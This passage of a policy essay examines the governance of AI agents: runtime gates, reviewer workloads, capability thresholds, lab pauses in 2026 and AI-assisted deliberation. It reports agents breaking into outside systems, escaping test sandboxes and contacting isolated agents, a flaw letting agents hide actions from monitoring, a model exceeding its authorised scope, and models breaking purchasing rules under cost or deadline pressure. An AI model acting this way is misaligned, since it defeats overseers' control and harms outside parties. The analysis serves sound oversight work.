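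The AI Act has the first half of this design, since the Commission must consider once a year whether the list of high-risk uses needs to change. Incident reports could supply the second half, but companies write them, and they cover only what the companies have found. The EPA would be in a similar position if it had to rely on factories to measure their own air pollution when they chose to.

Regulators could borrow more from the EPA without a new law. The Commission could announce, for instance, that it will open a review of the code of practice within 30 days of the fifth confirmed case in a year of an agent breaking into an outside system during a test. Under that rule, the review would have begun in the summer of 2026, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had disclosed four break-ins by the end of July, and other companies and researchers reported more in August. The number five is somewhat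 arbitrary, and the Commission would still have to deliberate about what to change.

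## Rules that machines enforce at the moment of action

Runtime enforcement divides the work much as Alaska's salmon management does. People decide beforehand what an agent may do, and a program enforces those limits as the agent acts, filling the role of the Alaska official who issues emergency orders.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) contrasts runtime enforcement with two more familiar controls, prompt instructions and access permissions. Prompt instructions make a bad action less likely but don't prevent it. Access permissions block actions, but they usually don't depend on what the agent did earlier. An agent may have good reasons both to read a database and to send email, and permissions that allow both also allow it to leak the data by email.

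### One request, step by step

Suppose a clinic's agent prepares insurance claims. It has read a patient's file and now proposes to email the notes from a knee operation to the insurer.

The software first identifies the agent making the request. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that show who authorised an agent, cover a stated purpose, expire, and can't be transferred by the agent. Here the credential might show that the billing manager authorised the agent to handle claims until six o'clock. Kaptein and colleagues would also register a hash, a short code calculated from the agent's definition, including its instructions and tools. A change in the code would show that the agent has changed since registration.

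Permissions come next. This agent may read files and email insurers, so the request passes. A request to delete the file would stop here.

The software then applies rules that take the agent's earlier steps into account. In Kaptein and colleagues' scheme, each rule produces a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that the action would break it, and the software combines them:

chance of breaking at least one rule = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

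Suppose the most sensitive item the agent has read ranks 3 on the clinic's five-point scale, which gives 0.6. The agent has also used 40 of the 200 steps it may take, which gives 0.2. The combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.2), or 0.68. The formula assumes that the rules are independent, and a rank of 3 out of 5 isn't a probability, so the clinic should use the score only to sort requests.

Suppose the clinic allows requests that score below 0.3, blocks those above 0.9 and holds the rest for a person. A clerk sees the held email, its recipient and a list of what the agent has read, and approves the request. The software could also have changed the request, for example by removing unrelated psychiatric notes from the attachment.

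Finally, the software logs the request, the score and the decision. Kaptein and colleagues insist that a rule always give the same answer to the same inputs, so that an auditor can repeat the decision later.

Revising the rules takes longer. If clerks approve nearly every request about knee operations, the clinic might approve those automatically. If a patient complains that her notes went to her former insurer, the clinic needs a new rule. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) describes an evaluation that lists cases the policy covers weakly or not at all, along with repairs to the policy. The clinic could use these lists to decide what to review.

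The automatic steps are fast. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a program that allows, blocks or refers an agent's commands to a person. In a small test by its developer, the program averaged a fifth of a millisecond per decision, although it blocked one command that it should have referred. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports a prototype with 25 rules and a median of 127 milliseconds between the end of a recorded step and the intervention. That is faster than a person can react, but a short action may already be over. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also reports checks that take less than a millisecond, but warns that this holds only when the system has no other load. Checks in a busy clinic would be slower, though probably still fast enough. Writing good rules and finding people to handle the referred requests are harder problems than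 speed.

### Where the 27 seconds come from

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, propose a larger system for whole companies. It has five layers:

- a discovery engine that finds the AI systems employees are using, including unauthorised ones;
- a classifier that scores each interaction for risks such as private data or false statements;
- a gateway that permits, modifies, denies or escalates the interaction, with a target of under 100 milliseconds;
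- a log that reveals any later tampering;
- a machine-learning component that recommends changes to the rules.

They argue that people are too slow to do the gateway's job, and cite a report by the security company CrowdStrike of "AI-enabled lateral movement in 27 seconds". Lateral movement is an intruder's spread from one computer to others. CrowdStrike (2026) gives 27 seconds as the fastest "breakout time", the period between an intruder's first access and movement to another system, that it had ever observed among criminal intruders. The average for 2025 was 29 minutes. In its announcement, CrowdStrike says that AI is speeding up attacks in general, but does not say that AI was involved in the 27-second case.

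The average, 29 minutes, is about 64 times as long as the fastest recorded time. Someone on duty with authority to disconnect a computer could act within the average time, but not if a committee had to agree first. These times are also for intruders, whereas much of the proposed system supervises a company's own AI tools. They are therefore better evidence for automatic defences against the fastest attacks than for this particular design.

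Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi have not tested the design and say that no prototype exists. They estimated on paper how quickly the system would have responded to three past incidents. They think it would have stopped an unauthorised post by an agent at Meta in under a second, but would have taken up to five minutes to respond to an attack through a compromised software package and up to 30 minutes to find employees' unauthorised use of AI. Even by their own estimates, the system might miss a 27-second window in the last two cases. They recommend at least six months of observation and tuning before it blocks anything.

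### Checking effects instead of training behaviour

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, makes stronger claims about what enforcement can guarantee. McCann draws one boundary around everything a system can do and another around everything its rules cover. Actions that no rule covers create risk, while McCann calls rules for actions the system can't take "theater". Companies usually draw the two boundaries separately, so the rules increasingly fail to match what agents can do as the agents gain new tools.

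His remedy is to make them the same by design. The agent's program can run any calculation, but its only way to send an email or change a record is to submit a structured request, which a single gate either carries out or rejects. The gate is meant to make some violations impossible, while training a model to behave well only makes them rarer.

McCann supports this with Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as obeying a policy. The gate avoids this problem because it only has to decide whether one request has the required permission. The theorem is weaker support than it may seem, because it rules out a perfect test of all programs but not a cautious test that also rejects some harmless ones. McCann also makes the practical argument that if monitoring covers 99% of an agent's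 actions, and each action independently has a 1% chance of escaping it, the chance that at least one escapes is 63% after 100 actions (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and almost 100% after 1,000. But real actions aren't independent, so an agent that repeats one well-covered task may never escape monitoring, while another may escape it every time.

McCann, who works for Mashin, a company that researches this kind of system, acknowledges two limits. Most existing agent software mixes calculation and action, so developers would have to rebuild it. The gate also enforces whatever policy it is given, even a bad one, so people still have to get the policy right. If the clinic's policy lets the agent email any insurer, the gate will deliver the knee notes even to the wrong one.

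### How well agents follow rules without a gate

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested what happens when a rule exists only in an agent's instructions. Twelve language models acted as purchasing assistants at a simulated company, and each had to choose among five suppliers of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier with an environmental certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without one charged $2,800. The instructions mentioned a state regulation on certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The researchers varied the regulation's wording and the fine for breaking it, and ran each condition 25 times.

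Overall, the models chose a certified supplier in 43.5% to 89.5% of cases. These figures exaggerate the rule-breaking, because in a third of the basic conditions the instructions said that certification was not mandatory. Under the strictest wording, where the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, ten of the twelve models always complied when the instructions mentioned no fine. When the instructions added that a fine of $2,400 was possible but unlikely, seven of the twelve stayed above 90%, but compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4. The expected fine was well below the extra cost of complying, and these two models seem to have treated it as a price.

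Deadlines had a larger effect. When the rule was worded neutrally, the fine was small and the request was urgent, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user wanted brought one model's compliance back to 100%, but no other model's rose above 45%. Percentages for single conditions are uncertain by about ten points either way, which is small compared with these drops. None of the twelve models was among the strongest of 2026, so stronger models might comply more often, although the study found that benchmark scores did not predict compliance.

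Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 violations, and in 96% of them the model's explanation mentioned the regulation. In the other 4%, about 270 cases, a supervisor who read only the explanation would not have known that a rule applied. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that companies have to monitor every transaction. That would have been easy in this experiment, because a short program could have looked up the supplier's certificate and refused the purchase regardless of the model's reasons. The case for a gate is therefore strong where a rule is this easy to check, but a rule such as "choose a reliable supplier" would be much harder to enforce.

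### Knowing who acted and undoing it

The insurer can't use the clinic's gate to decide whether to trust an email from an unfamiliar agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared systems for dealings between organisations. They compare agents to drivers, who benefit from training but still need traffic lights and number plates. An agent would carry an identifier, linked where necessary to a person or company responsible for it. Websites could give agents a separate channel and close it during an emergency while people kept using the site, much as South Korea's sidecar suspends program trading. "Rollbacks" would let somebody reverse an agent's action.

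Identifiers work only if others recognise them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a commercial platform can issue identifiers to its own agents, but agents that people run on their own computers have no comparable issuer, and nobody in an open network can compel them to get identifiers. The insurer could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, which would give honest operators a reason to register.

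Rollbacks are useful to a company even if no other company adopts them, but, as with trades, they don't suit every action. The clinic should therefore apply stricter checks before sending records, which it can't take back, than before making small payments. Chan and colleagues also warn of moral hazard, since people who can easily undo an agent's mistakes may supervise it less. They suggest charging users part of the cost, as insurers do.

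### How many reviewers it takes

Every request that the software holds needs a person's time. The number of people is:

reviewers = actions per hour × share held × minutes per review ÷ 60

If agents take 10,000 actions an hour and the software holds 1% of them for human review, people have 100 requests to review every hour. At two minutes each, that is 200 minutes of work, enough to occupy 3.3 reviewers without breaks. Covering every hour of the week would take 14 people working 40 hours each, not counting cover for holidays and illness.

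| Actions per hour | Share held | Minutes per review | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 2 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10 | 16.7 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 2 | 16.7 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 2 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 2 | 333 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 2 | 3.3 |

The load rises in proportion to each of the three factors. If a company's agents make a hundred times as many requests, the same staff can keep up only if the software holds a hundredth of the former share for review. The rules therefore have to become much better at picking out the requests that matter.

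Averages also obscure how long requests wait. Three reviewers can handle 90 requests an hour, so if 100 arrive each hour, 80 would be waiting after eight hours and the newest would wait almost an hour. Four reviewers can keep up, but if requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two minutes before a review begins. An agent that takes one step a second needs about 17 minutes for 1,000 steps. If the software holds ten of those steps for review, waiting and review add about 40 minutes, so managers will be under pressure to hold fewer.

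Reviewers may also stop reading requests carefully. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and the software holds every harmful one. The reviewers then see one harmful request an hour among 99 harmless ones, and each reviewer sees a harmful one about every three hours. Kaptein and colleagues fear that such approval becomes a rubber stamp, and Chan and colleagues expect people to ignore warnings that are too frequent or complicated. Neither paper measures how often this happens with agents. Airports have a similar problem with baggage screening, so they insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures to keep screeners alert and find out what they miss. A clinic could plant test requests in the same way, which would at least show whether its clerks were still reading them.

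### What rules miss

A rule can sometimes prevent a harm that nobody has thought of, because it doesn't always have to name the harm. The clinic can list the few things its agent may do and refuse everything else, or cap the agent's spending without predicting what it might wrongly buy. Ending OpenAI's test at the first unauthorised internet access would not have required anybody to foresee the attack on Hugging Face. Such broad limits also block useful actions, and the loss is greatest for agents that companies want because they can improvise.

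W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), made a more general argument in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). By his law of requisite variety, a controller needs as many responses as there are disturbances to counter, assuming that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under any one response. With four responses to 100 kinds of disturbance, at least 25 different outcomes remain, so the controller can't always produce the intended one. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi's gateway has four responses, while an agent with ten tools can combine them into 100,000 five-step sequences.

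For many actions, though, Ashby's assumption doesn't hold. If the software refuses a payment, no money moves, whatever was wrong with the request, so one response can counter any number of bad requests. His law is a serious problem where refusal is harmful, for example when an agent has to reorder a medicine that is running out. The controller then needs a response that fits the situation. A person can supply one, but only at human speed.

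Harm can also build up from actions that are each permitted, and Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn in *Who Governs the Machine?* that such actions can add up to a result nobody approved. If the clinic limits each purchase to $500, a thousand purchases can still cost $500,000. A daily limit of $2,000 would stop the spending after four $500 purchases, and *Bounded Agents* uses cumulative budgets of this kind for each session. To control what agents reveal, Kaptein and colleagues propose a shared ledger of what each agent has read, because two agents can together reveal something that neither could reveal alone. This works within one company, but no such ledger covers agents that belong to different companies, so harm that builds up between them could still go unnoticed.

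The checking software can fail too, and in many places at once. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers. Kurtz and Krawiecka put the losses at $5.4 to $10 billion. They blame "a single ungoverned automated agent", which is a poor description of a conventional security program, but the outage does show that one fault can disrupt many organisations when they depend on the same protection.

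Adding a second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two checkers that each miss 5% of harmful requests would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent, but up to 5% if both ran on the same model. Checkers can also interfere with one another, as trading halts did in August 2015. Companies can introduce updates gradually and decide in advance what happens when a checker stops working. The clinic might block outgoing records until the checker is running again, but still send appointment reminders.

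### Whether this is adaptive governance

Runtime enforcement is fast single-loop correction, because the software stops or changes actions but leaves the clinic's rules unchanged. Double-loop learning would mean asking whether the clinic should send whole operation notes to insurers at all, or whether an agent should handle them. People have to settle these questions, because patients, doctors and insurers want different things.

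The software contributes directly to information, compliance and infrastructure, three of the five requirements that Dietz and colleagues set out for adaptive governance. It does little to settle conflicts, and it can make people less ready for change if they take a full log as proof that everything is under control. The log mainly shows how the existing rules worked. It lists the email to the former insurer as an approved action, and the company learns that something went wrong only when the patient complains. A company that revises its rules from the log alone will therefore tend to correct needless refusals, which annoy its staff, sooner than harmful approvals, which affect outsiders.

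Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi's fifth layer makes this more likely because it would learn largely from enforcement records. They assign the rules, thresholds and exceptions to authorised people, but elsewhere describe a system that "evolves continuously" and cite autonomous policy adjustment as a precedent. Software that only recommends changes can help people notice problems sooner. But if it also adopts the changes, the company has automated the slow level of the arrangement, and nobody has weighed the patients' interests against the clinic's convenience.

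A two-level arrangement can therefore be part of adaptive governance for AI agents, provided that people outside the company can report harm and somebody has to reconsider the rules when they do. It suits the clinic's agent fairly well, because every email passes through a gate the clinic controls and a delay of a few minutes does no damage. It is much less suitable for agents that strangers run on their own computers, because there is no gate and nobody has the authority to install one.

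*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes a useful safeguard for agents behind a gate, which is to renew their credentials when the underlying model changes. Until it renews the credentials, the clinic could let the new model draft claims but not send them. A hash of the instructions and tools alone might not reveal that a supplier had replaced the model, so the clinic would also need to record the model's version, and the supplier would have to tell the clinic when that version changed.

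## Slowing the systems or speeding up the institutions

A gate like the clinic's can keep up with an agent's actions, but people have to review its rules whenever the model behind the agent changes. If models change faster than people can review the rules, either developers must slow down or institutions must speed up. These options are interchangeable in the model of Vasconcelos and colleagues, because only the ratio between the speed of change and the speed of adaptation matters. In practice, slowing down costs companies money, while the public may lose its say if institutions speed up.

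### Staged release and capability thresholds

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few users first and to more as it learns what they do with it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, which gave outsiders nine months to study the weaker ones. But a staged release can delay only harm that begins after release, so it would not have delayed the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents that OpenAI was still testing internally.

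Capability thresholds can apply earlier. A developer decides in advance that if a model shows a certain ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers unaided, work on it will stop until specified safeguards are in place. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes extending this to the whole industry. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work, and other developers would pause related work once they learned of the result. The developers would then study the capability, add safeguards, and resume after meeting agreed safety standards.

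A threshold works like a circuit breaker only if the company it restrains can't move it. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this pledge in February. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In adaptive management, people are expected to revise their rules based on what they have learned about the system. Here the company revised a rule that restrained it, and the new condition was about its rivals' progress rather than the model's safety.

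### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless held back parts of their work several times that year:

| Company and period | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with newer versions out by late November |
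| Anthropic, summer | Outside security tests and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, from November | The first stage of training its next major model | At least six weeks |

The August pause followed the Hugging Face attack. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety work. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

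OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they should have been isolated from. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

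One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February without knowing it was a security problem, but did not release a new version until OpenAI told them about the danger. The pause therefore also protected people with no connection to OpenAI.

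OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its released products, but according to The Straits Times, neither group had verified this.

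OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). By 26 November the company had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, which Mowshowitz mentions in passing in *AI #196*. Customers therefore waited at most about two months for a newer model. The wait alone doesn't show whether OpenAI had solved the problem or only reduced it.

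Anthropic's winter delay is different because no incident prompted it. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company delayed the start of training from November to January to strengthen security and alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people intend. The company had also reassigned more than 100 employees to this work and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The number of vulnerabilities fixed is hard to interpret because one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of trivial ones.

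These pauses were long enough for engineers to find and close particular holes, but far too short for legislatures to act. In the model of Vasconcelos and colleagues, an institution that adapts at a rate of 0.5 a year, as in the earlier example, would close about 1.5% of its gap in 11 days, 6% in six weeks and 39% in a year, and only if the technology stood still. In 2026, other companies carried on while one paused.

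### Proposals for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the American government. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

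- outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments;
- democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. That speed is not very impressive, because companies can endorse a slower pace in principle without giving anything up.

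Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. According to La Nación, it would require risk assessments for models that companies use only internally, and would let independent testers block a dangerous model. Regulators could also stop training above a capability threshold if the safeguards did not match that level of capability. There would also be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to stop a model from developing its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model in research on the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could get longer.

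Stock exchanges also use delays, but only to remove the advantage of being first. Amodei's wait is meant to slow the whole process. Its possible effect can be estimated for the case of a harm that doubles with each new generation of models, where a generation takes four months and the wait adds its full length to that. The limit of 1.44 doubling times for a continually adjusted correction then gives:

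| Wait per generation | Doubling time | Longest workable response lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 5.8 months |
| 14 days | 4.5 months | 6.4 months |
| 60 days | 6 months | 8.6 months |
| 90 days | 7 months | 10 months |

The 14-day wait gives the authorities less than three extra weeks. With a 60-day wait, the limit slightly exceeds the eight months that the EU needed for its quickest amendment to the AI Act, but those eight months don't include the time to notice the problem or make the new rule work. The real gains would be smaller, since staff can keep working with the previous model during the wait. Still, unlike a single pause, which only shifts everything later, a wait that recurs with every generation lowers the rate of change.

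### A yardstick for thresholds

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people's own capabilities grow. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, the main criterion would be whether people can still monitor the model. That is a sensible place to begin, because nobody can correct a problem before someone notices it.

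OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations:

perplexity = (1 ÷ probability the model gives the text)^(1 ÷ number of pieces)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure about each piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. The pieces can be words or parts of words, and companies divide text differently. Suppose two companies' models each give a sentence a probability of 1 in 10,000. If one company divides the sentence into four pieces and the other into eight, the first model's perplexity is 10 and the second's is about 3.2, although both predicted the sentence equally well.

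Companies could avoid that problem by testing on the same text and counting characters. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity doesn't measure gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at breaking into computers without crossing the threshold. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

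### Whether pacing can work

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common objection that Chinese companies will overtake American ones if the Americans slow down. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Following lets them, for example, train their own models on the output of American ones and copy techniques already shown to work. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese ones would lose about six months of fresh material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

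These are one analyst's estimates, and they depend on how much Chinese companies learn from released models. Holding back releases reduces competitiveness the least, but capabilities inside the companies continue to grow at the same rate. It would give hospitals and banks more time to prepare for a new model but, like any staged release, would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026. Limits on training would address such break-ins directly but reduce competitiveness more.

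Verification is a separate difficulty. In SiliconANGLE's *Pacing AI won’t solve the governance gap* (2026), guest columnist Emre Kazim recalls that the Soviet Union and the United States signed an arms-control agreement in 1972 without trusting each other, because each could watch the other by satellite. He expects outside inspection of AI companies to work better than collective restraint. A company can open its records to inspectors and still compete, but restraint requires it to give up sales. His position is close to that of Amodei, whose first step is embedded evaluators. The pilot review at OpenAI shows that such evaluators can find weaknesses the company missed, but also that confirming the repairs is a separate job.

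Kazim also asks who would decide the correct pace. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that democracies shouldn't decide it alone, and calls for a United Nations process in which the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks help set the standards. That would be fairer to those countries, but it would take longer to arrange, and the faster progress is in the meantime, the less development would be left for the process to pace.

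The American president has refused to impose a slowdown. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he made the vow in late September, the same day he signed the voluntary accord with AI companies. Amodei points out that the accord supports outside evaluators, so the president seems less opposed to inspection than to delay. States can still act unless Congress forbids it. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause.

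Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about both but doubts the larger strategy. Anthropic hopes its good practices will spread to its competitors, and admits that this works best when it is ahead. Mowshowitz replies that a company racing to stay ahead makes the others race too, and that even Anthropic's best practices are not nearly good enough.

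A slower pace also does nothing by itself to improve governments. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists what Amodei would do with the extra time: better operations, alignment research, better tests, and research into what happens inside models. Companies and their evaluators would do nearly all of this. He also mentions public deliberation, but a legislature with six more months and no additional technical staff may just start work six months later. Pacing is most useful if governments use the time to prepare, which would be worthwhile even without the pacing.

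### Institutions that notice sooner and revise more often

Deliberation was a small part of the delay in incidents such as the Medicare breach, so regulators could shorten their response time most by noticing problems themselves. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* illustrates slow deliberation by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree.

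Some regulators already collect data automatically. Under the American sulphur dioxide programme, instruments in power station chimneys measure emissions continuously, and the stations report hourly figures to the government. American securities regulators were slow to explain the flash crash of 2010, partly because no single record covered all exchanges. In 2012 the SEC ordered the industry to build one, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020. Automated monitoring is fast once it exists, but building this record took eight years, which is no faster than ordinary legislation.

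An AI regulator could require companies to give it access to records of tests and training runs, then search them for signs that an agent had left its permitted environment, as Anthropic did with its own records. These records should contain less private information than customers' conversations, so they are a better place to start. The regulator would also have to test whether agents could keep actions out of the records, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI.

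Information is useful only if officials can change a rule because of it. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, say that governments usually write a law and leave it alone for five or ten years. They propose adaptive governance instead, which they describe as fast, changeable and open to many participants. Governments would set binding minimum safety standards based on current knowledge, then revise them as they learn more. Officials could try out standards on a voluntary basis before making them compulsory.

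Reuel and Undheim's main example is the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Better algorithms could make a model just as dangerous with fewer calculations. Reuel and Undheim criticize the Act for having no provision to update the threshold, but the final text lets the Commission change it by delegated act. The EU has therefore adopted part of what they recommend, although the Commission still has to use this power.

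Reuel and Undheim acknowledge four risks in their approach: too little oversight, too little depth, uncertainty for companies, and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the agency meant to regulate it. Capture is the most serious for AI because, as they point out, most of the expertise is in companies with interests of their own. If an agency revises a rule every six months, the people most likely to comment every time are those a company pays to do so. A fast process is also hard to keep open to many participants because, as on the Great Barrier Reef, somebody has to read all the comments.

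### Deliberation with help from AI

Software can now do much of that reading. In early 2025, officials in Warren County, Kentucky, asked residents online what they wanted for the area's future. In about a month, nearly 8,000 people contributed some 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them, and an AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted and summarised the results. The tool made it practical to consult many people quickly, but voting on short proposals is a limited form of deliberation because people don't have to give reasons or respond to anyone else's.

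Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to automate more of the process in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). People in small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question, and a language model drafted several statements that their group might accept. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts. The system used these rankings to simulate an election and showed the group the winning statements. The participants criticised the group's preferred statement, the system revised it, and they voted again.

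The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. They also rated the system's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. An online citizens' assembly whose members matched the British population produced similar results. The successful statements gave weight to minority views as well as the majority's.

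A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals. The system also did not check facts. Participants exchanged written opinions through it instead of talking to one another, so the experiment can't show whether it would build the trust that Dietz and colleagues expected from meeting face to face. The experiment does show that a machine can draft a compromise, one of the slower jobs in a negotiation, about as well as an untrained person and much faster.

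In a later survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) told some respondents about deliberation that AI would help to run, and others about deliberation that people would run. Those told about the AI version were less willing to take part and expected the deliberation to be of lower quality. If people who distrust AI stay away, an AI-assisted consultation about AI would miss those whose objections are most important to hear. Attitudes may change once people have tried such a system, but the survey did not test this.

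*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes shortening the process further. It argues that democratic feedback takes years or decades while technology changes quickly, and that AI could apply values people have already endorsed to situations they have not yet considered. The AI would need what the paper calls a thick model of value, which records why people care about something as well as what they choose. Suppose a town has agreed to ban cars near its school so that children can walk there alone. A list of preferences would contain only the ban, but a thick model would also contain the reason for it. An AI representative could use that reason to infer that the town would object to fast delivery robots on the same pavement, and negotiate with the delivery company the same day.

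Edelman and colleagues say thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. They also recognise that such representatives are hard to hold accountable. Voters can question a councillor about a decision and remove her at the next election. If software misjudges what they want, it may be unclear whether to blame the developer, the agency that uses it or the people who described their values. Tessler's system leaves the last vote to the participants, but a representative that acts in real time would commit people to something before they had seen it.

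A town could check its representative by giving a random sample of its decisions to a panel of residents, who would deliberate without seeing the software's answer. A small sample would not prove much. If the panel agreed with 18 of 20 decisions, the true rate of agreement could still be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The software would be least reliable on new questions, which have no earlier decisions to compare with and which the town most wants answered quickly.

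### Which delays are worth keeping

Some political theorists think faster decisions can be less democratic even when they are accurate. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), William Scheuerman argues that the separation of powers assumes the branches of government work at different speeds. Legislatures are slow because many people with different interests have to debate general rules that are supposed to last. Executives are quick because they deal with events as they happen. When society speeds up, legislatures struggle to keep pace, and power moves to presidents and ministers, who can act without them. The short-lived American executive order on AI fits this pattern.

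The sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues in *Social Acceleration* (published in German in 2005) that people need more time to reach agreement as societies become more diverse and less bound by tradition, but faster technical and economic change leaves them less. Politics then mostly reacts to events that others have set in motion. Rosa's argument supports slowing the systems more than speeding up the institutions, because it implies that a legislature can decide faster only by leaving some people out.

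Delay has costs of its own, though. People whom a technology harms go on suffering while others deliberate, and well-funded companies can usually make better use of a long procedure than ordinary citizens can. Slowness is valuable only when people use the time to find out about a proposal, object to it and get it changed. Many of the delays in earlier cases did not give them that chance:

| Delay | What people could do with the time |
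|---|---|
| Consultation on the reef's draft zoning plan | Object before the plan became law |
| Processing the submissions | Wait |
| 29 days before OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach | Nothing, since nobody outside the company knew |
| Eight months without a new version of Brotli | Nothing, since nobody knew the old one was dangerous |
| A year before New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Prepare to comply, or lobby for changes |

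Among these delays, only the consultation was deliberation. Governments can cut the delays in the second, third and fourth rows without taking away anyone's say. Software can sort submissions, and a reporting deadline can make a company report sooner. The year in New York is a mixed case, because companies need some of it to prepare.

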